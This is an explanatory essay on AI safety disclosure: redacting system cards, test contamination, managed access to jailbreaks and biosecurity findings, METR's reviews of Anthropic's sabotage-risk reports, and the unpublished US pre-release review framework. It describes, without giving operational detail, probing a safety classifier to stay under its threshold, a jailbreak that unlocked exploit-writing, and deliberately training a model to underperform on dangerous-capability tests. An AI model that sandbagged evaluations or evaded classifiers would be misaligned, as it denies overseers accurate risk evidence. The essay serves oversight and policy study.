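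| **Decision threshold:** extra safeguards if the model matches the biologists' average | Public | All of it | Readers need it to check whether the developer kept its promise. |
| **Test questions,** with answers | Restricted | A note that the developer withheld them, and a few harmless samples | Some answers could help a misuser, and later models could learn them. |
| **Prompts that defeated a safeguard:** the wording of 12 | Restricted | The number of prompts and how long testers took to find them | Anyone could copy a working prompt. |
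| **Classifier settings:** the rating at which it blocks a request | Summary | How many dangerous requests it catches and how many ordinary ones it blocks by mistake | A misuser could adjust requests to stay just below the limit. |
| **Unresolved weakness:** one of the 12 prompts still works on 1 attempt in 20 | Summary | That one weakness remains, how often it works and when the developer will review it | Customers need to know that the safeguard is incomplete, but not how to defeat it. |

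Publishing the test design lets outsiders check the developer's conclusion. The developer might announce that its model scored 52%, below the biologists' 55%, and therefore needs no extra safeguards. But with only 200 questions, the model's true rate of correct answers could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 59%, so the developer has not shown that its model is weaker than the biologists. Readers can calculate this range only if the card gives the number of questions. They also need to know that the safeguards were off, because a model tested with safeguards on might score low by refusing questions it could answer.

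An average can hide a more serious problem. Suppose that each topic had 40 questions and the model answered 16, 18, 18, 20 and 32 of them correctly. The average is 52%, but the model scored 80% on one topic, and a misuser might need help with only that topic. Naming the topic would show misusers where the model is most useful, but publishing only the average would falsely reassure the public. The developer can publish the 80% score without naming the topic. It should also explain why its threshold uses the average across all topics, or change the threshold.

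The classifier's exact setting will not stay secret forever, because misusers can send the classifier many requests and see which ones it blocks. Withholding the setting still makes sense if the developer suspends accounts that probe it, since each attempt then risks the loss of an account. Even so, the developer should have other protections in place.

If the unresolved weakness lets 1 in 20 attempts succeed and each attempt is independent, a misuser who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success. If the developer suspends an account after three attempts, the chance is about 14% per account, though a determined person may open several. A card reporting that the safeguard stops "95% of attempts" would be accurate but misleading, so the developer should publish the success rate together with what it does about repeated attempts. If the remaining danger is too great, the developer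 should delay the release until it has repaired the weakness, since rewording the card would not reduce the danger.

The 12 prompts need a release event, as any restricted passage does. Even if the developer hosts the model itself, it should not publish the 11 repaired prompts the next day, because the same wording may work on other companies' models. It should first send the prompts privately to those companies and give them time to test their own safeguards. If people can download the model, publication may never be safe, because unrepaired copies will remain in use.

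A notice in place of the prompts could read: "We have removed the wording of 12 prompts because it could help people get dangerous answers from this or other models. We will reconsider this on March 1." Readers would learn what is missing and why, and someone trying to misuse a model would get nothing to try.

### Hiding embarrassment behind a safety label

The main objection is that a company can call a passage dangerous when it is only embarrassing or commercially valuable. The unresolved weakness is both dangerous and embarrassing, so the company could use the danger as an excuse to hide the embarrassment. TSA's managers misused the SSI label even though they had no product to sell.

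SB 53 partly separates the motives for redaction by openly allowing developers to protect trade secrets, so a developer with a valuable training method need not pretend that the method is dangerous. The law does not list embarrassment as a permitted reason. Each redaction notice should state the actual reason, because "safety or commercial sensitivity" would let readers assume the reason they found more respectable. ZwillGen, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that excessive trade-secret redactions may undercut developers' disclosures.

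Defenders of redaction reply that a reviewer can check the reason for each redaction later, because the developer has to write it down and keep the unredacted original. A false reason might also count as a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. This is a good answer if somebody reads the original, but SB 53 doesn't require the developer to submit it to anyone. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Even an investigation may not produce the originals quickly. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively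 with the state.

The act's whistleblower protections help to fill this gap. A developer may not retaliate against an employee responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents who, with reasonable cause, reports a violation to the attorney general. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who has seen both the redacted and unredacted versions of a system card is well placed to report when a "safety" redaction hides a bad result. But this safeguard depends on the courage of a few people and works only after the company has done something wrong.

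Newer laws are slowly introducing outside checks. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* reports that Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. In September 2026 California passed two laws on AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that audits remain voluntary, but an audit report must state whether the company followed its own safety standards and describe the audit's limits. An auditor may not examine its own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited subject at the company in the past 12 months. Governor Gavin Newsom also asked for recommendations by November 16 on whether independent organizations should verify companies' frameworks and transparency reports.

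*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), argues that companies should write their own disclosures and the state should check them, because companies have much of the relevant expertise and lawmakers need evidence before they can write better rules. It also concludes that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents. Its support for the act's approach is unsurprising, since that approach comes from an earlier report to California's governor. One of its writers now works for Anthropic and another for the state office that receives the incident reports. The argument for starting with disclosure is plausible, but until the checks exist, the state is mostly trusting companies without verifying what they disclose.

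Without waiting for the law, a developer can make its omissions more credible by deciding which results it will publish before it runs the tests. If it decides in January that every system card will report the share of dangerous requests its classifier catches, it cannot quietly drop the figure in June because the rate fell from 99% to 80%. Using the same headings in every card also makes a missing figure easy to notice. An author who is unsure about a passage can ask whether the company would have published it if the result had been good. If so, the company is probably withholding it out of embarrassment.

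The developer can also publish a digital fingerprint of the complete version on the day of release, a short code that a standard program computes from the file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different code, so a reviewer who opens it years later, perhaps after an accident, can confirm that nobody has rewritten it. The fingerprint doesn't show that the original was honest or complete, so the developer still needs outside reviewers with full access.

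### Publishing so much that a test stops working

A developer that publishes everything can ruin its own tests through what researchers call contamination. Companies train models on large collections of internet text, which may come to include a published test and its answers. A later model can then score well by remembering the answers, so its score no longer measures its ability.

The effect of publishing test questions depends on what the test measures. Suppose someone publishes 50 of the 200 questions in the invented test, and the next model learns all 50 answers. If its true ability is still 52%, it will score about 64% and cross the developer's threshold of 55%. The developer may then add safeguards that the model doesn't need. Or it may blame contamination for the high score, which leaves it without a working test to show whether the next rise is real.

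Contamination of a safeguard test makes a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests it has never seen. If it is tested on 200 requests and has learned to refuse half of them because the list was public, it will refuse 95% overall. Its measured failure rate will be 5%, but the true rate, which applies when a misuser words a request in a new way, is 10%.

A developer could also deliberately train a model to score low on a test of dangerous abilities, because a high score may commit the developer to costly safeguards under its framework. If the questions are public, the developer can train the model to answer exactly those badly while the model keeps most of the underlying knowledge. Regulators and outside testers therefore have reason to keep questions from developers. SB 53 does not list the integrity of tests among its reasons for redaction, but it requires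 only summaries of assessments, so a developer can withhold the questions anyway. The developer should still say in the card that it has withheld them and why.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding errors in the test. If 20 of the 200 answers in the developer's key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly would score only 90%. The biologists in the invented example could find some of these errors because they have already taken the test. The developer could invite them to dispute the answers and then publish the number of corrections.

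Some test makers add a unique string of characters to their files so that companies can find them and remove them from training data. This works only if companies search for the string and nobody copies the questions without it. A more reliable method is to write two sets of questions of similar difficulty, publish a harmless one and keep the other private. Suppose a new model scores 75% on 40 published questions and 52% on 160 private ones. A gap this wide is unlikely to be chance, so the developer should suspect that the model has seen the published set. It can check by giving both sets to an older model trained before the questions were public. If the older model shows the same gap, the published questions are easier. If it doesn't, the developer should base its decision on the private score and report both scores.

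## Giving restricted AI safety findings to people who can use them

Engineers at other companies need the wording of the 12 prompts in the invented system card to test their own models, but the developer cannot safely publish it. Instead of staying silent, the developer can use managed access, which means releasing restricted material to vetted people under conditions.

The SSI rules are a form of managed access backed by law. AI developers have mostly relied on voluntary agreements instead, so who learns what depends on how the agreement is worded. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit supported by six large AI companies, outlined how managed access could work for tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons. According to its *Annual Report* (2025), some results would go to the public, some only to networks of trusted experts, and the rest would stay private.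 Sharing results with trusted experts requires someone to decide who qualifies.

### Whom to admit and on what terms

In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). Carter and Butchello interviewed developers, funders and biosecurity experts about AI tools such as models that design proteins. They sorted the tools into four risk levels and matched each level to a kind of user.

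| Risk level of the tool | Who may download all of it | Who may use it on the developer's computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identified users with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Identified users who also have a reason to need it | Identified users with a relevant affiliation |
| 4, high | Identified users who also have a specific project that needs it | Identified users who also have a reason to need it |

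To confirm an applicant's affiliation, the reviewer can check their email address and their employer's website. To confirm that the applicant has a reason to need the tool, the reviewer needs firmer proof of identity, such as a video call or a passport, and some sign of scientific work, such as publications. To confirm a specific project, the reviewer reads the grant documents or telephones a colleague of the applicant.

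The right-hand column is more lenient because a developer that hosts a tool can watch how people use it and cut them off, but can't take back a downloaded copy. The same reasoning applies to some safety findings. A company can keep a restricted set of questions on its own computers and let outsiders run tests against it without giving them the file. It can't do this with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, because anyone who reads a short prompt can remember it.

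Recipients also need to know what they may share. Carter and Butchello would let users share level 2 tools with people who meet the same conditions, and would forbid any further sharing at levels 3 and 4. They suggest a signed agreement at those levels because people click through website terms without reading them.

The small organizations in Carter and Butchello's case studies mentioned the expense of vetting, including staff time, lawyers' fees and computers. Universities with high staff turnover may struggle to keep even simple checks going. Larger institutions, such as the American national laboratories, already have the staff. Carter and Butchello want research funders to pay for shared platforms so that each laboratory doesn't have to invent its own procedure.

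Every additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a document in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 6% with six recipients and about 40% with 50. Before sending a document, an author should ask what each recipient could repair or check with it, because sending it to someone who would merely find it interesting adds risk without any benefit.

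### Sharing among competitors

In March 2025, all the members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists these as vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. For example, a jailbreak is a vulnerability, a group that tries to break into a developer's systems is a threat, and a model's skill at cyberattacks could be a capability of concern.

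The agreement also limits what a member may do with a competitor's information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security, such as improving safeguards, designing safety tests and planning for incidents. A member that learns how a rival's model became good at finding software flaws could presumably use that information to test its own model for the same ability, but not to build a better product.

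Lawyers had to be involved because competitors who exchange private information can violate antitrust law. The forum built legal and technical arrangements to avoid this, but in June 2026 its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee that companies still needed clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law lets them share (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

Members have used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, and the forum has drawn on this material to write guidance on prompts that could serve either research or misuse. In May 2026 it said that the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies. Its public accounts do not describe any of these improvements or give the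 number of flaws shared, the number repaired, or how often members declined to share something, so outsiders have to rely on the members' word that the system works.

The forum could publish totals without helping attackers much, and may soon have a good way to do so. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the forum proposed a public scale for rating jailbreaks in November 2026. The scale grades a jailbreak by how much ability it gives the user, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. The forum is taking comments until December 21. If members adopt the scale, the forum could announce each year how many severe jailbreaks they had shared and how many still worked. Someone other than the company whose model failed should assign the grade, because that company has a reason to choose a low one.

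The forum also warns against rules under which private sharing would trigger legal reports, since companies would then share less. This is a fair concern for early warnings and near misses, but a poor reason to keep serious incidents inside the group. California's reporting duty depends on what happened, not on whom the company has told, so a member can warn its competitors and still report to the state.

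### Outside reviewers of unredacted reports

California's law does not require anyone to read a developer's unredacted report, but Anthropic has let an outside organization do so. METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, received redacted and unredacted drafts of a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. It asked for more evidence and got some in writing and some in conversation, and both the report and METR's review went through several revisions. METR (2025) found that the reasons Anthropic had made public justified the redactions on balance.

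Anthropic repeated the arrangement in 2026 for its report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) again had the unredacted text and judged the redactions on four criteria, including their general scope and whether it agreed with the stated reasons. It also marked where its conclusions depended on evidence the public could not see. METR published two versions of the review, each with an appendix on how it had worked and what had changed between versions, so readers can follow how its opinion developed (METR, 2026).

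Checking redactions was not enough for the next report, which covered the risk that models might automate AI research. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any particular redaction, so a reviewer who only compared the redacted and full texts would have had nothing to do. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the argument relied heavily on private evidence, including the company's internal tests and its monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR sent more than two dozen questions and received answers. Reviewers therefore need access to the evidence behind a report more than they need its redacted text.

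All three reviews concern Anthropic, which volunteered for them, and their visible result is revised documents. They are decent evidence that Anthropic did not abuse redaction in the cases METR examined, but they don't show how companies that have never given a reviewer access use it.

METR has been frank about the weakness of its position. Some of its earlier arrangements required the company's approval for evaluation reports. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that its public evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 left out details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of this affected the conclusions or the tone. That is probably true, but readers have to trust METR's word instead of OpenAI's.

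METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that METR ran on better terms in early 2026. Companies could not veto the whole report, but any of them could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its private information. They could also redact or anonymize that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR concluded that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Outsiders cannot count refusals under these terms, because they cannot distinguish a company that withdrew from one that METR never approached.

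### The DNA-screening case

Companies that print custom DNA for laboratories use software to compare each order with known toxins and pathogens before filling it. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether AI tools could redesign a toxin so that the software would not recognize it. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available models to generate thousands of variants of the poison ricin on a computer, then tested them against the screening systems of two DNA suppliers. The variants got through, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*.

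Jacob Beal, who works on screening software at the research company RTX BBN, helped set the criterion for whom to tell. The team could include anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours, because telling people already that close to the problem added little risk. The group worked confidentially for ten months and sent a fix to DNA companies around the world. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reported that the fix greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work. The paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025, after companies had installed the fix.

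Other scientists could not check the study without the data and code, but publishing them might show someone how to evade screening. Microsoft consulted government agencies, biosecurity organizations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that others could build on the work, and some wanted restraint.

The team's solution was to give the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* sets out the terms:

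- Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want to do.
- A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request.
- IBBIS sorts data and code into tiers by hazard, from harmless summaries to the working software.
- Approved users sign an agreement suited to what they receive, including a promise not to disclose it.
- IBBIS can release material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organization takes over if IBBIS closes.
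- Microsoft paid for an endowment to keep the program running indefinitely.

These are the most complete terms among the arrangements described here. The endowment is especially useful because IBBIS does not have to ask Microsoft for money each year and can admit or refuse people as it sees fit. Microsoft's description includes no procedure for handling a leak and no count of requests or refusals, so an outsider cannot tell whether the committee is strict or whether anyone has applied.

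The successful repair is also weaker evidence for managed access than it first appears, because the screening companies got their fix during the ten months of private work, before IBBIS held anything. The later arrangement adds a chance for other scientists to find mistakes in the study and improve on it. That still matters, because most of the same team published *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) in July 2026, which suggests that they do not think the patch fully solved the problem.

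The DNA suppliers have since made the private stage more regular. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi explain in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that weaknesses in screening software tend to appear in several products at once, so a supplier that announced a fix could direct an attacker to other suppliers' tools. A consortium of companies and biosecurity experts has therefore signed data-sharing agreements modeled on cybersecurity practice and is setting up a permanent working group. It has already had to coordinate its response to more than one study. Developers of AI models face much the same problem.

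### A clearinghouse for software flaws

An American executive order of June 2026 creates a clearinghouse, reportedly named GOLD EAGLE, to collect reports of software vulnerabilities from many finders and pass them to the people who can repair them. AI has made this job larger, because models such as Anthropic's Mythos can now find flaws. Developers already give some vetted defenders early access to such models. Meserole cited Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which manage access to the models rather than to findings.

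He also advised policymakers to strengthen the channels that companies and agencies already use before building new ones, because trust takes time to develop. One advantage of a central body over a club of developers is that it can reach the owners of software that no AI company makes. But a single list of unrepaired flaws would be very valuable to a spy or a criminal. The operators could reduce the damage from a theft by deleting the technical details of each flaw once the software's maker has confirmed receipt, and keeping only a reference number and a deadline.

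Companies will want to know what else the government may do with their reports. Meserole asked for clarity about when the public could obtain sensitive information that a company had volunteered. Some companies may fear that an intelligence agency would exploit a flaw before anyone fixed it. The forum's list of permitted uses is a good model, and a similar list could bind any trusted partners chosen under the federal framework for reviewing AI models.

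Judging the clearinghouse's value will require figures that only its operators can supply: how many flaws it received, how many the makers fixed, and how long the fixes took. Publishing these figures every quarter would not reveal any of the flaws.

### Who is left out

**Small developers.** The forum's agreement helps the largest companies most. Six companies learn about a new jailbreak while a smaller competitor does not, and a misuser whose prompt stops working on the big companies' models will try the smaller company's. The forum says it started with its members because they build the most advanced models. It plans to test sharing with other companies at the frontier, but that would still leave out most developers.

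A better remedy is to decide separately who gets access to each finding. A neutral tester could try a new jailbreak on other companies' public models and privately warn any company whose model fails. A small developer would then receive the one prompt it needs without joining the forum or seeing anyone else's secrets. The tester would need each company's permission to test its model, which most would have good reason to give.

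**Independent researchers.** People outside the companies find many of the flaws but can have trouble reporting them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report a jailbreak, although companies can usually fix one once they know about it. Both work for organizations that do AI safety research, so they have an interest in easier access, but the gap they describe also hurts the companies. Each developer can close its part of the gap by publishing one address for reports and promising in writing not to punish researchers who follow its rules.

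Telling an open-source developer about a jailbreak does less good when the developer cannot repair the copies people have downloaded. An open project with hundreds of volunteers also cannot promise to keep a secret. But it can use a defense that does not reveal the attack. The DNA companies received improved screening software, and most of their staff never needed to see the altered toxins. The forum intends to develop safety tools that are too sensitive to publish, and it could offer open projects a version of them, such as a filter that blocks known jailbreaks. A skilled person could probe the filter to learn what it blocks, so the forum should first test how much the filter reveals.

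Carter and Butchello found that tests of legitimacy tend to favor people at rich, established institutions over those at newer organizations, particularly in the Global South. A scientist at a young laboratory may have no institutional email address, no long list of publications and no biosafety officer to sign a form. Their interviewees recommended flexible criteria, free or cheap access, and having a person review unusual applications that an automated check would reject. Hosted access also helps because users don't need expensive computers. Some foreign scientists might avoid a platform run by the US government, and some researchers fear that identifying themselves could lose them funding or expose them to intimidation. An international body such as IBBIS is better placed to reassure them, provided that it keeps applicants' names private.

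An evaluator that needs a company's permission to do its work has a reason to stay on good terms with that company. METR has publicly criticized its own arrangements, which counts in its favor, but a less scrupulous reviewer could accept the same terms and keep quiet about them. The best remedy is for someone other than the managers under review to choose the reviewer. Anthropic has part of such a system, since its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, may request an outside review of its risk reports. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary, the trust had not done so for the August 2026 report. Optional reviews are a weak safeguard, so a company should commit in advance to a review of every report, or at least of a random selection. Until the law requires audits, as Illinois will from 2028, reviewers' independence has to be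 written into their contracts.

### Terms for an access agreement

1. **Purpose.** The material covered and the uses allowed, with all others forbidden.
2. **Admission.** Published criteria, a named person or committee that decides, a deadline, and written reasons for a refusal, which the applicant can appeal.
3. **Repetition.** Who else may see the material, and which conclusions a recipient may publish without the owner's approval.
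4. **Redaction.** The owner may ask a reviewer to remove dangerous details, but the reviewer states how many passages it removed and whether it agreed.
5. **Withdrawal.** Either side may leave, and the other may announce that it has.
6. **Repair.** Recipients report by a set date whether the finding affects them and what they have fixed.
7. **Leaks.** Recipients report a leak within a day, and a named person warns everyone exposed and decides whether to publish.
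8. **Payment.** Who pays for vetting, storage and review, with fees that do not depend on the result.
9. **Legal duties.** Sharing under the agreement does not replace a report that the law requires.
10. **Ending.** The event that will release the material, a review date, and a successor if the holder closes.
11. **Figures.** Yearly totals of requests, refusals, leaks and repairs.

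## The unpublished United States rules for reviewing AI models

In the summer of 2026, the United States government set up its own managed-access system, in which officials examine the most capable AI models before release and help choose who gets them first. The terms are in a seven-page framework that the White House showed to selected companies but has not published. METR could read Anthropic's unredacted reports and tell the public whether it agreed with the redactions, but no independent reviewer has publicly done the same for the framework.

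### The executive order of June 2

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

The benchmark measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", roughly how well it can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks, decides whether a model has reached that level.

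Trump did not order agencies to classify the framework. Under it, developers can ask whether a model counts as covered, give the government access to the model under confidentiality rules, and help select "trusted partners", the organizations that get the model early to strengthen their defenses. The government may have the model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to those partners. Public release comes after that, so the total delay could be longer than the 30 days that several news reports described.

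The order does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It also gives no one a right to enforce it against the government, so a developer that thinks a review was unfair cannot use the order as grounds to sue.

In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order left "covered frontier model" undefined and that reviews could miss risks if major developers declined to take part. Secrecy about the results would not be new, since Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements that gave a federal standards agency early access to their models without providing for public reports on the tests.

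### How a private letter switched off two models

Ten days after the order, the government took a much stronger step. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that began a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that wants the government's rules for AI models made public.

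It was an is-informed letter. Exporters normally check published regulations to learn whether a sale needs a license. In an is-informed letter, the Commerce Department tells one company that a named export now needs a license, and the company breaks the law if it goes ahead without one. A public statute and public regulations authorize these letters, but each letter goes only to the company concerned. The letter is binding because the company has actual notice of it, much as an EU decision can bind a named company that has received it.

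Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of computer chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Keeping those letters private makes sense because a public letter would alert the suspected buyer, who could then look for another supplier. Commerce has often followed the letters with public restrictions.

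The letter to Anthropic was far broader. It required a license before any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use the models. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The law firm Mayer Brown analyzed the legal grounds in an article on Mondaq. Commerce relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation about exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither had been used before to support a worldwide license requirement for every foreign person. Commerce had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, and those opinions were still on its website.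 A bill before Congress would have given Commerce power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought Commerce lacked it. A company that had read all the public guidance would have reached the opposite conclusion from the letter.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, which it said other public models could find without a jailbreak. Mayer Brown, relying on press reports, describes a more serious method that unlocked the model's ability to find unknown flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. Because Commerce published no account, outsiders could not tell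 which version was right, or whether officials had singled out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Department of War.

Anthropic's customers were worse off, since the letter cut off their service but was not addressed to them. Legion LegalTech, a customer whose employees in Canada used Fable 5, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

Commerce relaxed the requirement on June 26 with a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but left the controls on Fable 5 unchanged. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, which probably left the court little to decide in Legion's lawsuit. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, a Reuters report, quotes the withdrawal letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for security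 risks in the models, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable and future models".

OpenAI limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 models at the government's request, without a public order. On June 26 it released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step toward wider access, and it made the models generally available on July 9. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

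### A framework for invited companies

On August 3, a White House official said that the framework had been complete by the August 1 deadline but would not describe its contents. Asked about the framework, which the president had not ordered classified, the official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft.

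The next day, officials went through the text with invited companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies attended. The officials said they would not publish the text but planned a public event to promote it later in the month, according to Semafor.

Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on those meetings, who described it in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks". Those risks could include help with biological weapons, which the cyber benchmark does not measure, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government reviews models for it.

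During the review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs everyone who uses it and limits its own employees' access. Officials from several parts of the administration take part. They encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. Testing a nearly finished model gives better evidence about the product people will use, but it leaves less time to fix any problems the reviewers find.

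The framework does not cover open models, which anyone can download. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering adding them. Leaving them out is hard to defend on safety grounds alone, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy and an early review would therefore be more useful for open models than for closed ones. The exclusion makes more sense as a way to avoid burdening developers of less capable models.

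These accounts come from anonymous sources, though different news outlets reported much the same main points. Some people at the briefing told Mitchell that officials gave little guidance on how the system would work. Others said this was because the framework would change with the technology.

The government has continued to use the framework. Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and that the process was "productive". But neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even reveal that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

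### Thirty records and no release

On August 7, Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework with four agencies. The request, *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), also covered records on the participating companies and the legal authority for the review. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources for the search.

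Protect Democracy sued on September 1. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), the group asked the court to order a release by the end of that month, arguing that each new model went through the review under rules nobody could examine in time. It did not ask for the classified benchmark. The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request.

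Despite that agreement, the government refused on October 30 to release anything, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government's letter came with a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it so that a judge can review the refusal. Protect Democracy posted both documents on its website, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes them.

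| Withheld records | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects national security information, but only if an official has properly classified it. In August a White House official described the framework as unclassified. Either that official was mistaken, or somebody classified the text later. Executive rules have long allowed officials to classify a document even after someone has requested it, under strict conditions. A judge would want to know who classified the framework and when. The government also maintains that no part of the 60 pages can be released separately, which is hard to believe because the document repeats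 at least some of a published executive order.

**Exemption 3** covers information that another statute protects, here the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law protects threat information that companies share with the government, so it might cover parts of the messages about partners, but it is an odd reason to withhold a framework that the government wrote.

**Exemption 4** protects confidential business information. The government says it identified the trusted partners from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. This is its most convincing ground, since a rival could use such a list to approach a developer's best customers.

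**Exemption 5** protects legal advice, communications with the president, and the drafts and opinions that officials exchange before a decision. It clearly fits the draft order but fits the framework less well, because the exemption for internal deliberation does not normally cover a policy the government has adopted. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed his own request and called final decisions like this one "textbook public records". The privilege for presidential communications is broader and may be the government's better argument, although officials weakened any claim to confidentiality when they showed the text to companies.

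The first message about trusted partners in the index dates from June 25, five weeks before the framework, so the government was clearing companies' customers before it had finished the written rules. The only record the government produced on legal authority is a draft from May, written before both the order and the framework. The agencies may have done no separate legal analysis, or their search may have missed it.

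No court had ruled on the refusal by early November, when Bot Mutiny reported it. The judge could read the 60 pages in private, as the appeals court did with the airline directive in Gilmore's case, and then order the government to release a redacted copy. If Protect Democracy wins, the government would probably still withhold the partners' names, but might well have to release most of the seven pages.

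### Whether "voluntary" is accurate

The framework appears to be legally voluntary. No published statute, regulation or order requires a developer to submit a model, and the government has announced no penalty for staying out. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, objects on Protect Democracy's behalf that the process has no legal authority. But officials don't need a statute to invite a company to cooperate. The objection is stronger against the Commerce letters, which compelled Anthropic to act.

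Developers may also want the review. Government hackers could find a weakness that a company's own testers had missed, and the company can tell customers that its model has been reviewed. The Congressional Research Service worried that too few developers would join, which implies that they are free to refuse.

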